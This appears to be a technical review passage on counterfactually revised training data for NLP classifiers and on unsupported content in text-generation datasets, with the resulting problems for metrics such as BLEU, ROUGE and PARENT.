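For natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues sampled 2,500 premise-hypothesis pairs from SNLI. For each of the two labels a pair did not have, workers wrote one revision that changed only the hypothesis and one that changed only the premise, giving four revisions per pair. Three other workers checked each label, and the researchers settled any disagreements. After discarding about 9 percent of the data, the researchers had 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 revised ones.

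Workers took about five minutes to revise a review and about four to revise a sentence. They received $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and the whole study cost $10,778.14.

### Results on film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers, including a support vector machine (SVM) that uses weighted word counts, a Bi-LSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, and BERT. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on original and then on revised test reviews:

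| Training reviews | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revised | 87.8 / 76.2 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

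On revised reviews, the SVM and the Bi-LSTM trained on 1,700 originals did little better than chance, while BERT lost only about five points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT lost less because it had been pretrained on much more text, in which the spurious patterns may not have held. Models trained only on revised reviews failed on the originals, because the same genre words appear with the opposite labels in the revisions.

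Models trained on both original and revised reviews did well on both. BERT scored 1.7 points lower on original reviews than it did when trained on the same number of reviews, all original. In the linear models, words such as "horror" and "romantic" stopped being strong predictors. Collecting more original reviews was a poor substitute for revision. With eleven times as many originals, the SVM got only 60.9 percent of the revised reviews right, and adding the 1,700 revisions raised this to 76.2 percent.

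The revised reviews may also be easier to classify. An SVM trained and tested on revisions scores 11 points higher than one trained and tested on originals, probably because the editors expressed the new opinion with plain words such as "great" and "bad".

Kaushik and colleagues also deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews. The remaining text fits either label, but an SVM trained on it still classified 57.8 percent of the intact test reviews correctly, and a Bi-LSTM 60.2 percent. BERT got 49.2 percent, so it learned nothing useful from the remaining text.

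A model trained on both original and revised texts might learn to recognise the revised ones and apply different rules to them. This is possible for the reviews, because BERT could tell original from revised ones 77.3 percent of the time. On the sentence pairs, BERT did about as well as always answering "revised".

### What a hypothesis-only model must score

The revised SNLI pairs allow a sharper test, because a revised premise keeps the original hypothesis and changes the label. The table compares BERT, which reads both sentences, with a Bi-LSTM that reads only the hypothesis. Accuracies are in percent:

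| Model | Training pairs | Original | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| BERT | 8,300 original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| BERT | 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| Hypothesis only | 8,300 original | 60.2 | 20.5 | 46.6 |
| Hypothesis only | 8,300 original and revised | 44.0 | 25.8 | 43.2 |
| Hypothesis only | 500,000 original | 69.0 | 15.4 | 53.2 |

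The hypothesis-only model scores low on revised premises because of how the data is designed. Each hypothesis appears again with two revised premises, one for each label the original pair did not have. The model does not receive the premise as input, so it predicts the same label each time.

If that answer was correct for the original pair, it is wrong for both revised pairs. This happens for a share a of the hypotheses. For the remaining share, 1 − a, the answer was one of the two other labels, so it is right for exactly one of the two revised pairs. The accuracy on revised premises is therefore

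a × 0 + (1 − a) × ½ = (1 − a)/2.

When a is 69.0 percent, the formula gives 15.5 percent, and Kaushik and colleagues measured 15.4. For the model trained on 8,300 original pairs, the formula gives 19.9 percent, and the measured score was 20.5. For the model trained on both originals and revisions, it gives 28.0 percent, and the measured score was 25.8. The formula is exact when both scores come from the same hypotheses, so this last gap suggests that the test sets didn't match completely.

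The average accuracy over an original pair and its two revised premises is (a + (1 − a))/3, or one third, for any a. Adding these revisions therefore makes the hypothesis alone useless for predicting the label. This holds for whole sentences as well as single words, so it is a stronger condition than the balance Gardner and colleagues ask for.

BERT scored 90.4 percent on the originals and 54.3 percent on revised premises. By the formula, it would have scored only 4.8 percent on the revised premises if it had ignored the premises, so it evidently used them much of the time, as Srikanth and Rudinger later found for RoBERTa. Training on revisions raised the score to 64.6 percent with only 8,300 pairs, though BERT then scored 4.3 points lower on the originals than when trained on 8,300 original pairs.

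The formula doesn't apply to revised hypotheses, because the workers wrote new sentences. The hypothesis-only model trained on all of SNLI got 53.2 percent of these right, while always choosing the most common label gets 34.6 percent. The workers had evidently kept some of the original writers' habits. For example, when they turned an entailment into a contradiction, "no" was among the words they inserted most often. Kaushik and colleagues also report the model's average over the two kinds of revision. It is 34.3 percent, which is close to guessing, but the model got 15.4 percent on revised premises and 53.2 percent on revised hypotheses.

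### A linear model of why revision helps

Models trained on the revised film reviews were also more accurate on other kinds of text than models trained on the same number of original reviews. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0 to 85.1 percent on Amazon reviews, from 79.3 to 82.9 percent on Twitter posts and from 85.3 to 89.4 percent on Yelp reviews. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts, improved by 15.7 percentage points on Amazon reviews.

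These test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts. When Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) balanced them in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, the benefit remained, but its size depended heavily on the test data. Naive Bayes gained only 4.3 points on Amazon, while BERT gained 3.3 points on Amazon, 2.3 on Yelp and 10.2 on Twitter.

To explain it, they use a small linear model with a hidden common cause z, a causal feature x₁, a spurious feature x₂ and a label y, here a number. One can think of x₁ as the words that express an opinion and x₂ as the words that name a genre. In the simplest case, with independent noise terms u of variance 1,

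x₁ = z + u₁, x₂ = z + u₂, y = x₁ + u₃.

A linear regression that predicts y from both features gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. Although x₂ correlates with y, it adds nothing once x₁ is known.

Now suppose that the regression receives only a blurred version of x₁, with added noise of variance s. The weights become

3/(3 + 2s) for x₁ and s/(3 + 2s) for x₂.

They are 0.6 and 0.2 when s = 1, and both are one third when s = 3. The spurious feature becomes useful because it carries information about z, and so about the part of x₁ that the noise hides. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data is in a similar position because it represents the meaning of a text imperfectly.

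Revising a text corresponds to setting x₁ independently of z. Each genre then occurs with both positive and negative opinions, so x₂ no longer correlates with y, and the weight on x₂ is zero even if x₁ is noisy.

Kaushik and colleagues also consider a version in which the label causes the words, as when a reviewer's opinion determines what the reviewer writes. The regression then relies on x₂ even without blurring, because the opinion can't be fully inferred from the words. Revision again removes the correlation. They call the analysis speculative and acknowledge that its few clean variables differ from real text.

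### Noise in the edited and unedited words

The linear model leads to a testable prediction. If the edited words are like x₁, replacing them with random words in the training data should make a classifier rely more on spurious features and do worse on other kinds of text. Replacing the unedited words instead should make the classifier rely less on spurious features and do better on other kinds of text, relative to its accuracy on familiar reviews.

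Kaushik and colleagues replaced between 0 and 100 percent of each kind of word in the 1,707 original training reviews and trained each classifier five times. These are the accuracies, in percent, without noise and with all the words of one kind replaced:

| Test reviews | SVM, no noise | SVM, edited words replaced | SVM, unedited words replaced | BERT, no noise | BERT, edited words replaced | BERT, unedited words replaced |
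|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| Revised IMDb | 51.8 | 17.1 | 74.3 | 82.2 | 31.8 | 81.0 |
| Amazon | 73.2 | 46.5 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |

The SVM's accuracy changed as predicted. With noise in the edited words, it fell to about chance on Yelp and Amazon but stayed well above chance on IMDb, where the spurious patterns still hold. With noise in the unedited words, it fell by almost 10 points on IMDb and rose on every other dataset.

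BERT fits the prediction less well. Replacing 10 to 30 percent of the unedited words raised its accuracy to about 85 percent on Yelp and about 79 percent on Amazon, but replacing all of them lowered both scores well below their starting points. Reviews contain far more unedited than edited words, so full replacement leaves only scattered fragments of the original, which BERT may not process well without the surrounding sentence. Even so, BERT lost much less accuracy on Yelp than it did from noise in the edited words.

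For natural language inference, the researchers used words that people had highlighted as the reasons for a label. Replacing these words cut BERT's accuracy by about 20 points on SNLI and by 21 to 32 points on other test sets. Replacing the remaining words cut it by 6.2 points on SNLI and by 2.3 to 5.5 points on the other sets, so accuracy on unfamiliar data still fell, but by less. The comparison also favours the highlighted words, because the researchers had selected examples with at least ten of them, and many of those examples had few other words to replace.

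Software apparently could not identify the causal words as the human editors had. The SVM scored 75.9 percent on Yelp when the words replaced were those that a network's attention weights marked as important, and 74.4 percent when the other words were replaced. Selecting words by their influence on the network's output, measured with gradients, did not reproduce the pattern either.

### Comparisons with ordinary data of the same size

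For natural language inference, revised training data helped much less on ordinary test sets. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared RoBERTa trained on the 8,300 original and revised SNLI pairs with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary ones. The two did about equally well on MNLI, and both did better than a model trained only on the 1,700 originals. Adding revisions therefore helped, but only about as much as adding ordinary SNLI pairs.

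BERT's 20-point advantage on revised premises came from test pairs produced by the same editing process as the training data, so MNLI is a fairer measure of whether the training carries over to other text.

Huang and colleagues suspect that minimal editing makes the data too repetitive. The original and revised pairs contain 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary pairs. They also cite experiments by Khashabi and colleagues on yes/no questions, where revised data did no better than ordinary data when both cost the same per example. If editing a sentence takes a worker as long as writing a new one, revisions have no obvious advantage as training data. Huang and colleagues still recommend revisions for test sets, where they can reveal weaknesses that ordinary examples do not.

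RoBERTa trained with the revisions did worse on a test of negation than RoBERTa trained on the 1,700 originals alone. In this test, every hypothesis ends with "and false is not true", which doesn't change whether the hypothesis is true but adds a word typical of contradictions.

### Edits that cover only some relevant features

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) use an example to explain why revision can do harm. The premise mentions a lady with two children who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. A worker makes the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". From the original and revised examples, a model can learn that only the verb matters to the label, and not, for instance, the number of children. It may then fail on a hypothesis about three children.

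One analysis uses a model where the label y is +1 or −1, and each feature equals y times a fixed mean, plus noise. Relevant features keep this relationship in new data, and spurious ones don't. In ordinary training data both kinds predict the label, so a linear regression uses both. A revision reverses the label and gives the edited features values typical of the other class. If workers edit all the relevant features, the spurious ones occur equally with both labels in the combined original and revised data, so the regression gives them no weight. If workers edit only some, the relevant features they leave unedited also get no weight, for the same reason.

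Let the noise have variance 1, and let the squared means add up to 1 for the relevant features and to 1 for the spurious ones. Let m be the part of the relevant total that belongs to edited features. Joshi and He measure a model's error by the average squared difference between its predictions and those of the ideal model, which uses all the relevant features and none of the spurious ones. On test data where the spurious features carry no information,

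error with ordinary training = 1/6,

error with partial editing = (1 − m)/(2(1 + m)).

The second error is zero if workers edit everything relevant (m = 1) and one half if they edit nothing relevant (m = 0). It exceeds 1/6 when m is below 1/2. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 0.767 because their derivation omits the covariance between the edited and unedited relevant features, which exists because both depend on the label. Their qualitative conclusion still holds, but partial editing does harm in fewer cases than they claim.

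To look for the effect in real data, they sorted the SNLI revisions by type of edit, such as replacing single words, inserting words or changing a negation. They then trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 revisions of one type. After training on insertions, it scored 79.3 percent on new insertions, 67.8 on single-word replacements and 55.0 on negations. When trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs instead, it scored 74.9, 75.2 and 69.3 on the same three tests. The negation test has only 80 examples, but training on insertions also lowered accuracy on the 406 single-word replacements.

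Two further experiments limit the finding. When single-type revisions made up only 10 percent of 7,000 training pairs, the harm largely disappeared because the ordinary pairs supplied the other relevant features. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, training on single-word edits improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested.

Including more types of edit also raised accuracy on MNLI, with the amount of training data held fixed. As the training sets grew, revisions beat ordinary SNLI pairs only up to about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, the ordinary pairs did better, probably because new revisions repeated the same few kinds of edit. Joshi and He also found that revisions helped less with a better pretrained model. BERT scored 60.2 percent on MNLI with revisions and 59.7 without, but RoBERTa scored 70.0 with them and 73.8 without.

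They also traced the negation problem to the revised hypotheses. Including the revisions raised the share of contradictions among SNLI hypotheses with a negation word. On MNLI examples that contain such a word but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 55.7 percent after training with revisions and 63.3 percent after training on ordinary pairs. The workers' revisions broke some spurious patterns but also strengthened another: hypotheses that share most of their words with the premise were more often entailments in the revised data.

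### Automatic revision

If software could write the revisions, cost would matter less and the edits might be more varied. In their 2020 paper, Kaushik and colleagues also tried four style-transfer programs, which turn positive sentences into negative ones and vice versa. The resulting data gave better accuracy on other kinds of text than the same number of original reviews in only 8 of 48 comparisons, although the paper says it often did. Human revisions did better than the programs in every case.

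Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, got better results by building the revisions around a trained classifier. The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original data and use its gradients to find the words that most influence each correct prediction.
2. Blank out these words and train T5, a language model that fills in gaps, to restore them when given the correct label. When given a wrong label, T5 incurs a penalty for producing the original words.
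3. Give T5 the text with its gaps and a different label, so that it writes something new.
4. Keep the result only if the classifier agrees that it fits the new label.

The program produced the contradiction "The men riding horses" from the premise "A group of men riding bicycles in a line" and the hypothesis "The men riding together". The penalty in the second step raised the share of outputs that fitted the new label from 42 to 69 percent.

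Wen and colleagues started with 20,000 SNLI pairs and averaged accuracy over six test sets outside SNLI's ordinary test data. For the smaller version of BERT, the average was 60.4 percent without revisions, 65.4 with human revisions and 68.4 with automatic ones. Replacing words with synonyms, which leaves the label unchanged, gave only 61.0, so the gain didn't come just from having more text. The comparison between automatic and human revisions is less even, because the human editors had revised only a small part of the 20,000 pairs. For the larger version of RoBERTa, the averages were 75.1 percent without revisions, 78.1 with human revisions and 78.3 with automatic ones.

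The classifier in the first and last steps learned from the same artifacts that the method is meant to remove. Wen and colleagues therefore use only examples that it classifies correctly, assuming that it then relies on the right words. But an artifact usually leads to the correct label in the training data, so this filter can't rule out that the classifier relied on one. The words that the classifier selected agreed only moderately with those that people had highlighted.

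Newer methods have a large language model write the revisions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the two-word phrases most strongly associated with a label, then samples examples containing each phrase and has the language model write versions with a different label, so that the phrase occurs with conflicting labels. This method targets only the artifacts that its search finds, whereas the human editors needed no list of artifacts. *CoBA* (2025) drops the requirement that changes be minimal. It has a language model break a text into short statements that each relate two things, and uses these statements to write new texts that counter several biases at once.

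BERT and RoBERTa have at most a few hundred million parameters, so the results above don't show how much a far larger language model would gain from revised training data. The smaller benefit for RoBERTa in two of the studies suggests a larger model would gain less. Researchers can still use edited examples to test a model that only its developer can retrain, as Balepur and colleagues did when they edited a science question for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

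Revision may also be useful for reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to improve a rejected answer, or worsen a preferred one, in a single respect such as accuracy. But the edit may also change other things, for example by making a more accurate answer longer. The method therefore adds pairs labelled as ties, many of which match both answers with an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful for that question, so the reward model should learn not to prefer the longer one.

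## How text-generation datasets are mined and how much of them is unsupported

Builders of text-generation datasets usually mine their references from existing text because new ones are expensive. At the $0.65 that Kaushik and colleagues paid for each revised film review, new references for the 728,321 biographies in WikiBio would have cost about $473,000. Matching rules pair each source with a reference on the same subject, but nobody checks whether the source supports everything in the reference.

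### The matching rules of three datasets

Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016), in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, made WikiBio from the English Wikipedia of September 2015. They took every article listed by Wikipedia's biography project that had an infobox, and paired the infobox with the article's first sentence. This procedure doesn't require the sentence and the infobox to share any facts. The average sentence has 26.1 tokens, of which only 9.5 also occur in the infobox. The other 16.6 include punctuation, words like "was" and "an", and paraphrases of the infobox, so not all of them are unsupported.

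The first sentence and the infobox can even disagree, as they do for the linguist Frederick Parker-Rhodes, whose month of birth is March in the sentence and November in the infobox. Lebret and colleagues suspect that somebody edited one without changing the other. *Generating Descriptions from Structured Data Using a Bifocal Attention Mechanism* (2018) applied the same procedure to 170,000 French and 50,000 German biographies.

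*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017) introduced RotoWire, which pairs professionally written reports on NBA basketball games with the statistics of those games. Each statistic is a record with a type, an entity and a value, for example points, Russell Westbrook and 50, and a game can have more than 600 records. The report and the statistics only have to belong to the same game, so journalists can also draw on their knowledge of earlier games and their opinions about the players. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) sorted the reports' unsupported statements and found that the largest group concerns history. Others concern the schedule or express subjective judgments.

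*Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* (2019) found that some games in RotoWire have two reports, one in the training data and the other in the validation or test data. A model may therefore be evaluated on a game whose statistics it saw in training. The paper also describes a new collection of 3,752 reports from the same website. The four shortest were not reports on a game, and one of them announced a postponement.

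XSum consists of 226,711 pairs of source texts and summaries, taken from BBC news articles. Each article opens with an introductory sentence, typically written by the article's author. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018) uses this sentence as the summary and the rest of the article as the source. The sentence is easy to extract because the BBC's web pages mark it with its own HTML class, as *What is this Article about?* (2019) explains.

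This rule can make a reference unsupported even if the full article supported it. A journalist who gives a fact in the introduction doesn't need to repeat it, so removing the introduction can remove the fact from the source. In one pair, the reference dates a London mayoral election to 2016, but the rest of the article never gives the year.

The papers on XSum report that about 36 percent of the single words and 83 percent of the two-word sequences in the summaries don't appear in the articles. The 2018 paper presents this as a sign that the summaries rephrase the articles instead of copying them. But new facts also introduce new phrases, so these counts can't distinguish rephrasing from unsupported content.

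*XL-Sum* (2021) extended the method to BBC articles in 44 languages, with more detailed rules. The summary has to be in the first two paragraphs and partly in bold, and the remaining text has to be at least twice as long as the summary. These rules concern only layout and length, and none involves comparing the contents of the two texts.

CNN's bullet points, which Hermann and colleagues had turned into fill-in-the-blank questions, also serve as reference summaries. Li and colleagues report that the bullet points contain less unsupported content than XSum's references. They attribute the difference to the bullet points being written by people, but people also wrote the BBC introductions that XSum uses as references. A likelier reason is that CNN's bullet points summarise an article that is complete without them.

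### What annotators had to remove from ToTTo

For one dataset, the builders mined sentences and then had people correct them, so the amount of unsupported content is on record. Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ToTTo*, wanted pairs in which one sentence describes a few cells of a Wikipedia table. They left out infoboxes to avoid an overlap with WikiBio and searched for candidates with three rules:

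1. The sentence and the table are on the same page and share a number that isn't a date and has at least three non-zero digits. This rule supplied 35.8 percent of the pairs.
2. The sentence is on the same page as the table and matches at least three different cells in one row. This supplied 29.4 percent.
3. The sentence contains a link to a page whose title begins with "List", and the table on that page has a link back to the sentence's page. This supplied 34.7 percent.

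The number rule finds most of the sentences about statistics, such as election results and census figures. Matching three cells from the same row works because a row usually describes one event. The link rule gives the most varied pairs, but Parikh and colleagues warn that it adds more noise, since the sentence may have little to do with the table.

Annotators then reviewed about 214,500 of these pairs. They first highlighted the cells that supported the sentence, and also accepted support from the page and section titles. A phrase counted as supported if the table stated it or logically implied it. Only 69.7 percent of the sentences had any support, so almost a third of the pairs that had passed a matching rule were unusable.

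Next, the annotators deleted every phrase that the highlighted cells did not support. They changed 85.3 percent of the sentences and cut the average length by 40 percent, from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens. Pairs without any support never reached this step, so the 85.3 percent presumably applies only to the other 69.7 percent of pairs. In that case, about one mined pair in ten (0.697 × 0.147) was fully supported before editing.

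One sentence says that of the 17,219 inhabitants of Rawdat Al Khail, a district in Qatar, 77 percent were at least 20 years old and 23 percent were younger. The revised sentence kept only the district's name and total population. A rule that looks for shared numbers would accept the original pair because of the 17,219, although the original sentence is mainly about age.

Parikh and colleagues work through a detailed example about the German sprinter Gabriele Becker. The table lists her international competitions. For 1995, it has one row for the 100 metres at the World Championships and one for the relay. According to the mined sentence, she won the German under-23 title over 100 metres and was then selected for the 1995 World Championships, both individually and in the relay.

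The annotator highlighted the cells for the year, the championships and the two events. The German title is not an international competition and does not appear in the table, so the annotator deleted it, along with the statement that she was selected. This left a fragment that began with "she". In the next step, annotators could replace one pronoun or other unclear phrase with a name, and had to fix the grammar. The finished reference is "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay."

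Parikh and colleagues don't say which rule found this pair, but it could have been the rule about three matching cells. Both the row for the individual race and the sentence contain "1995", "World Championships" and "100 m". In the sentence, however, "100 m" belongs to the German title, so that match would be a coincidence.

Annotators didn't always agree on what a table supports. When three people annotated the same pair, all three highlighted exactly the same cells 73.7 percent of the time, and they often disagreed about verbs. After a final grammar check, the references averaged 17.4 tokens. Parikh and colleagues call them completely faithful to the source, but human raters in their evaluation judged 93.6 percent of a sample faithful, even though they also accepted facts found only in another annotator's reference. In a separate sample of 100 sentences, 12 required background information.

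Parikh and colleagues had people revise mined sentences rather than write new ones, because sentences written from scratch often lack variety. They cite Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues, who found artifacts in hypotheses that crowd workers wrote. Revising mined sentences keeps some of the variety of Wikipedia's prose, but people still have to read every pair.

### Rates in WikiBio, XSum and E2E

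In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) asked three crowd workers per example whether everything in a WikiBio reference could be inferred from its infobox. By majority vote, 62 percent of the references contained information that could not be inferred from the infobox.

The workers often disagreed, and their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.30. Kappa is 0 if people agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Two workers who each answered "supported" at random 38 percent of the time would agree on 53 percent of the pairs (0.38² + 0.62²), so a kappa of 0.30 corresponds to agreement on about 67 percent. Dhingra and colleagues found that workers sometimes disagreed about what a reader can reasonably infer, as one would expect in cases like Filippova's, where someone born in Paris is probably French. The 62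 percent figure therefore depends a good deal on how strictly people read, though only a very lenient reader would consider WikiBio clean.

The evidence on XSum is stronger. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) trained annotators in two pilot studies, then had three of them mark the unsupported words in the references for 500 articles. They counted a reference as containing unsupported content only if all three annotators had marked at least one of the same words, and 76.9 percent of the references met this criterion. In 73.1 percent, the journalist had added information that wasn't in the article, and 7.4 percent misrepresented or went beyond information in the article, with some references doing both.

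Most of the additions are probably true. Maynez and colleagues assumed so without fact-checking the references. In their example, a journalist writes "President Obama" although the article mentions only Barack Obama and the office of president. A newspaper reader would not object, and Maynez and colleagues also think a summary may include background knowledge if it is correct.

XSum's pairs of articles and reference summaries are still in use. *Bridging the Data Gap* (2026) builds a Hindi summarization dataset from them. Even an accurate translation of a reference summary would keep any claims that the article does not support.

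References that people write for a particular source, rather than mine, can also diverge from it, even when the source is only a few words long. For E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions, crowd workers turned short lists of attributes, such as the type of food and the price range, into sentences. Parikh and colleagues class these references as clean, but other researchers found that some left out attributes or added information, and released a corrected version.

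### Scoring an output against a divergent reference

Unsupported content in the test data distorts the scores of every model, even those never trained on the dataset. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) note in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of evaluation practice, that almost all the common metrics for generated text compare it with a reference. The two most popular, BLEU and ROUGE, count n-grams, or sequences of n words. BLEU is based mainly on the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. ROUGE originally measured the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output, though researchers often combine both shares in one score.

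Dhingra and colleagues illustrate the problem with the WikiBio entry for the musician Michael Dahlquist. The infobox gives his dates of birth and death, his birthplace (Seattle, Washington), the place where he died (Skokie, Illinois), his occupation (drummer) and his instrument. The reference gives his dates and says that he was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, which the infobox doesn't mention. Dhingra and colleagues invented three outputs that all begin with his name and the correct dates:

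| Rest of the output | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| was a drummer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| was a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The first output is false, but it has the highest BLEU score because it shares "in the" and "band" with the reference. The third is correct and includes the most information from the infobox, but it has the lowest ROUGE score. Its score is low because it lacks the words about the band, which no system could have derived from the infobox, and contains "Washington", which is not in the reference. BLEU normally scores a whole test set, so these single-sentence scores only illustrate the problem.

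Gehrmann and colleagues point out that a metric can also give a higher score to an output with unsupported information similar to that in the reference. They describe a related problem in translation, where metrics may fail to reward a good translation if the reference has the stilted style typical of translated text.

### How PARENT uses the table

PARENT, the metric in the last column, compares an output with both the reference and the table. It uses an estimate, w(g), of the probability that the table supports an n-gram g. In the simpler of two versions, w(g) is the share of the words in g that occur anywhere in the table. For the Dahlquist table, w is 1 for "Seattle", 0 for "Silkworm" and 0.5 for "Seattle band". The other version uses the training pairs to estimate how often a word appears in the reference when a given word appears in the table, so it can count some paraphrases as supported.

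Precision measures how much of the output is correct. If r is 1 when an n-gram of the output also occurs in the reference and 0 when it does not, the n-gram earns

r + (1 − r) · w(g).

A word sequence thus gets full credit if it appears in the reference, and otherwise as much credit as the table supports. Among the single words after "was a drummer" in the false output, "in", "the" and "band" each score 1 because they are in the reference, and "California", "Grateful" and "Dead" score 0. In the output about Seattle, "Seattle" and "Washington" score 1 and "from" scores 0. PARENT averages the credit separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words, then takes the geometric mean of the four averages.

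Recall measures how much of the relevant information the output contains, and has two parts. The first is the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output, with each n-gram weighted by w(g). If repeated n-grams are ignored, it is

recall of the reference = (sum of w(g) over reference n-grams in the output) / (sum of w(g) over all reference n-grams).

As a single word, "Silkworm" has a weight of 0, so an output loses no credit for omitting it, though it does lose credit for omitting "Seattle".

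The second part is recall of the table. For each record, PARENT finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both the record and the output, and divides its length by the length of the record. It then averages the results over all records. Without punctuation, Dahlquist's birth record is "December 22 1965 Seattle Washington". The output that ends with "was a drummer" covers three of these five words, and the output about Seattle covers all five.

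PARENT combines the two parts as

recall = (recall of the reference)^(1 − λ) · (recall of the table)^λ.

The PARENT score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. To compute recall, PARENT multiplies an output's recall of the reference, weighted by 1 − λ, by its recall of the table, weighted by λ, so an output needs both to score well. A system that copied the table's values without forming sentences would match too little of the reference. Researchers can tune λ if they have human judgments. Otherwise, they set 1 − λ to the reference's own recall of the table, which gives less weight to a reference that omits most of the table. On WikiBio, λ averages 0.6. By this measure, the average reference covers only about 40 percent of its infobox, so WikiBio's references omit information from the table as well as add information that isn't in it.

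This design has two weaknesses. First, an unsupported n-gram earns full credit if it also appears in the reference. Dhingra and colleagues accept this because a system is very unlikely to produce "Silkworm" without a hint from the table, but a model can easily guess "french" in Filippova's example, or the weekday at the end of a headline. Second, the simpler version of w(g) ignores how words relate. "A drummer from Skokie, Illinois" would wrongly present the drummer's place of death as his home, yet both place names would earn full credit.

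### Agreement with human judges

To test the metrics, Dhingra and colleagues showed crowd workers a table and two texts and asked which text summarised the table better. They collected 8,800 choices on 1,100 WikiBio tables and scored each of 16 models based on how often people preferred its outputs. They computed the correlation between these scores and each metric's scores. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative correlation means the metric tends to give worse models higher scores.

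They did this once for four very different kinds of model and once for 13 settings of the best kind, a pointer-generator network, which can copy words from the table:

| Metric | Compared with | Four kinds of model | 13 settings of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | reference | 0.518 | −0.585 |
| BLEU | reference | 0.548 | 0.407 |
| BLEU with the table's values as extra references | reference and table | 0.688 | 0.587 |
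| Facts extracted from the output | table | 0.753 | 0.763 |
| PARENT, simpler version | reference and table | 0.912 | 0.763 |

The last column matters most to an engineer choosing settings for a single model. An engineer who used ROUGE would tend to choose a worse setting. Extracting facts works as well as PARENT here, but it requires training a separate model to turn sentences back into tables. The figures for the four kinds of model are less reliable, because a change in one of only four points can change the correlation a lot.

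Much of PARENT's advantage comes from its use of the table. Averaged over the two tests, its correlation is 0.838. It falls to 0.328 without recall of the table and to 0.168 without the weights w(g).

The workers also compared the models' outputs with the references themselves. They preferred the pointer-generator network's sentences to those from Wikipedia, which scored 0.40 and 0.20 respectively on the scale that Dhingra and colleagues used. This is partly because the instructions told workers to penalize any information that wasn't in the table, even if it was true and valuable. The network's outputs were better than the references by the standard of the task, though this doesn't necessarily mean that it writes better biographies than Wikipedia's editors. BLEU can't show that an output is better than its reference, because an exact copy of the reference gets the highest possible score.

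When Dhingra and colleagues tested the 13 settings only on references without unsupported content, BLEU's correlation with the judges was at its lowest. These references omitted much of the table, and BLEU penalised outputs that included more of it, while the judges did not. PARENT's correlation stayed high whatever the share of supported references.

On WebNLG, where people wrote the references from the data, the metrics hardly differ. The average correlation with human ratings of grammar, fluency and meaning was 0.815 for BLEU and 0.846 for the version of PARENT that accounts for some paraphrases. PARENT is also much better at ranking models than at comparing single sentences. When two outputs for the same table were compared, the one PARENT scored higher was the one the worker chose about 60 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for BLEU and 50 percent expected by chance.

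Summarization has the same problem with reference-only metrics. Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.197 between ROUGE's single-word score and human judgments of whether a summary was faithful to its article. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) cites their study as a reason to compare summaries with the source. However, it gives the share of generated summaries with hallucinations as over 30 percent, while Maynez and colleagues found more than 70 percent.

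A classifier that estimates whether the article entails the summary did better, with a correlation of 0.431. It was trained on MNLI, one of the inference datasets whose hypotheses partly reveal the label, so it may have weaknesses too. Maynez and colleagues warn that a system could exploit such a measure by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails. They therefore recommend combining the measure with a metric that uses references.

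Divergent references can't fully explain why ROUGE is a poor measure of faithfulness. The survey by Li and colleagues lists correlations of 0.15 to 0.17 between three versions of ROUGE and faithfulness on XSum, and 0.08 to 0.12 on the cleaner CNN/Daily Mail data. One wrong name can make a summary false even though it still shares nearly all its n-grams with a correct one.

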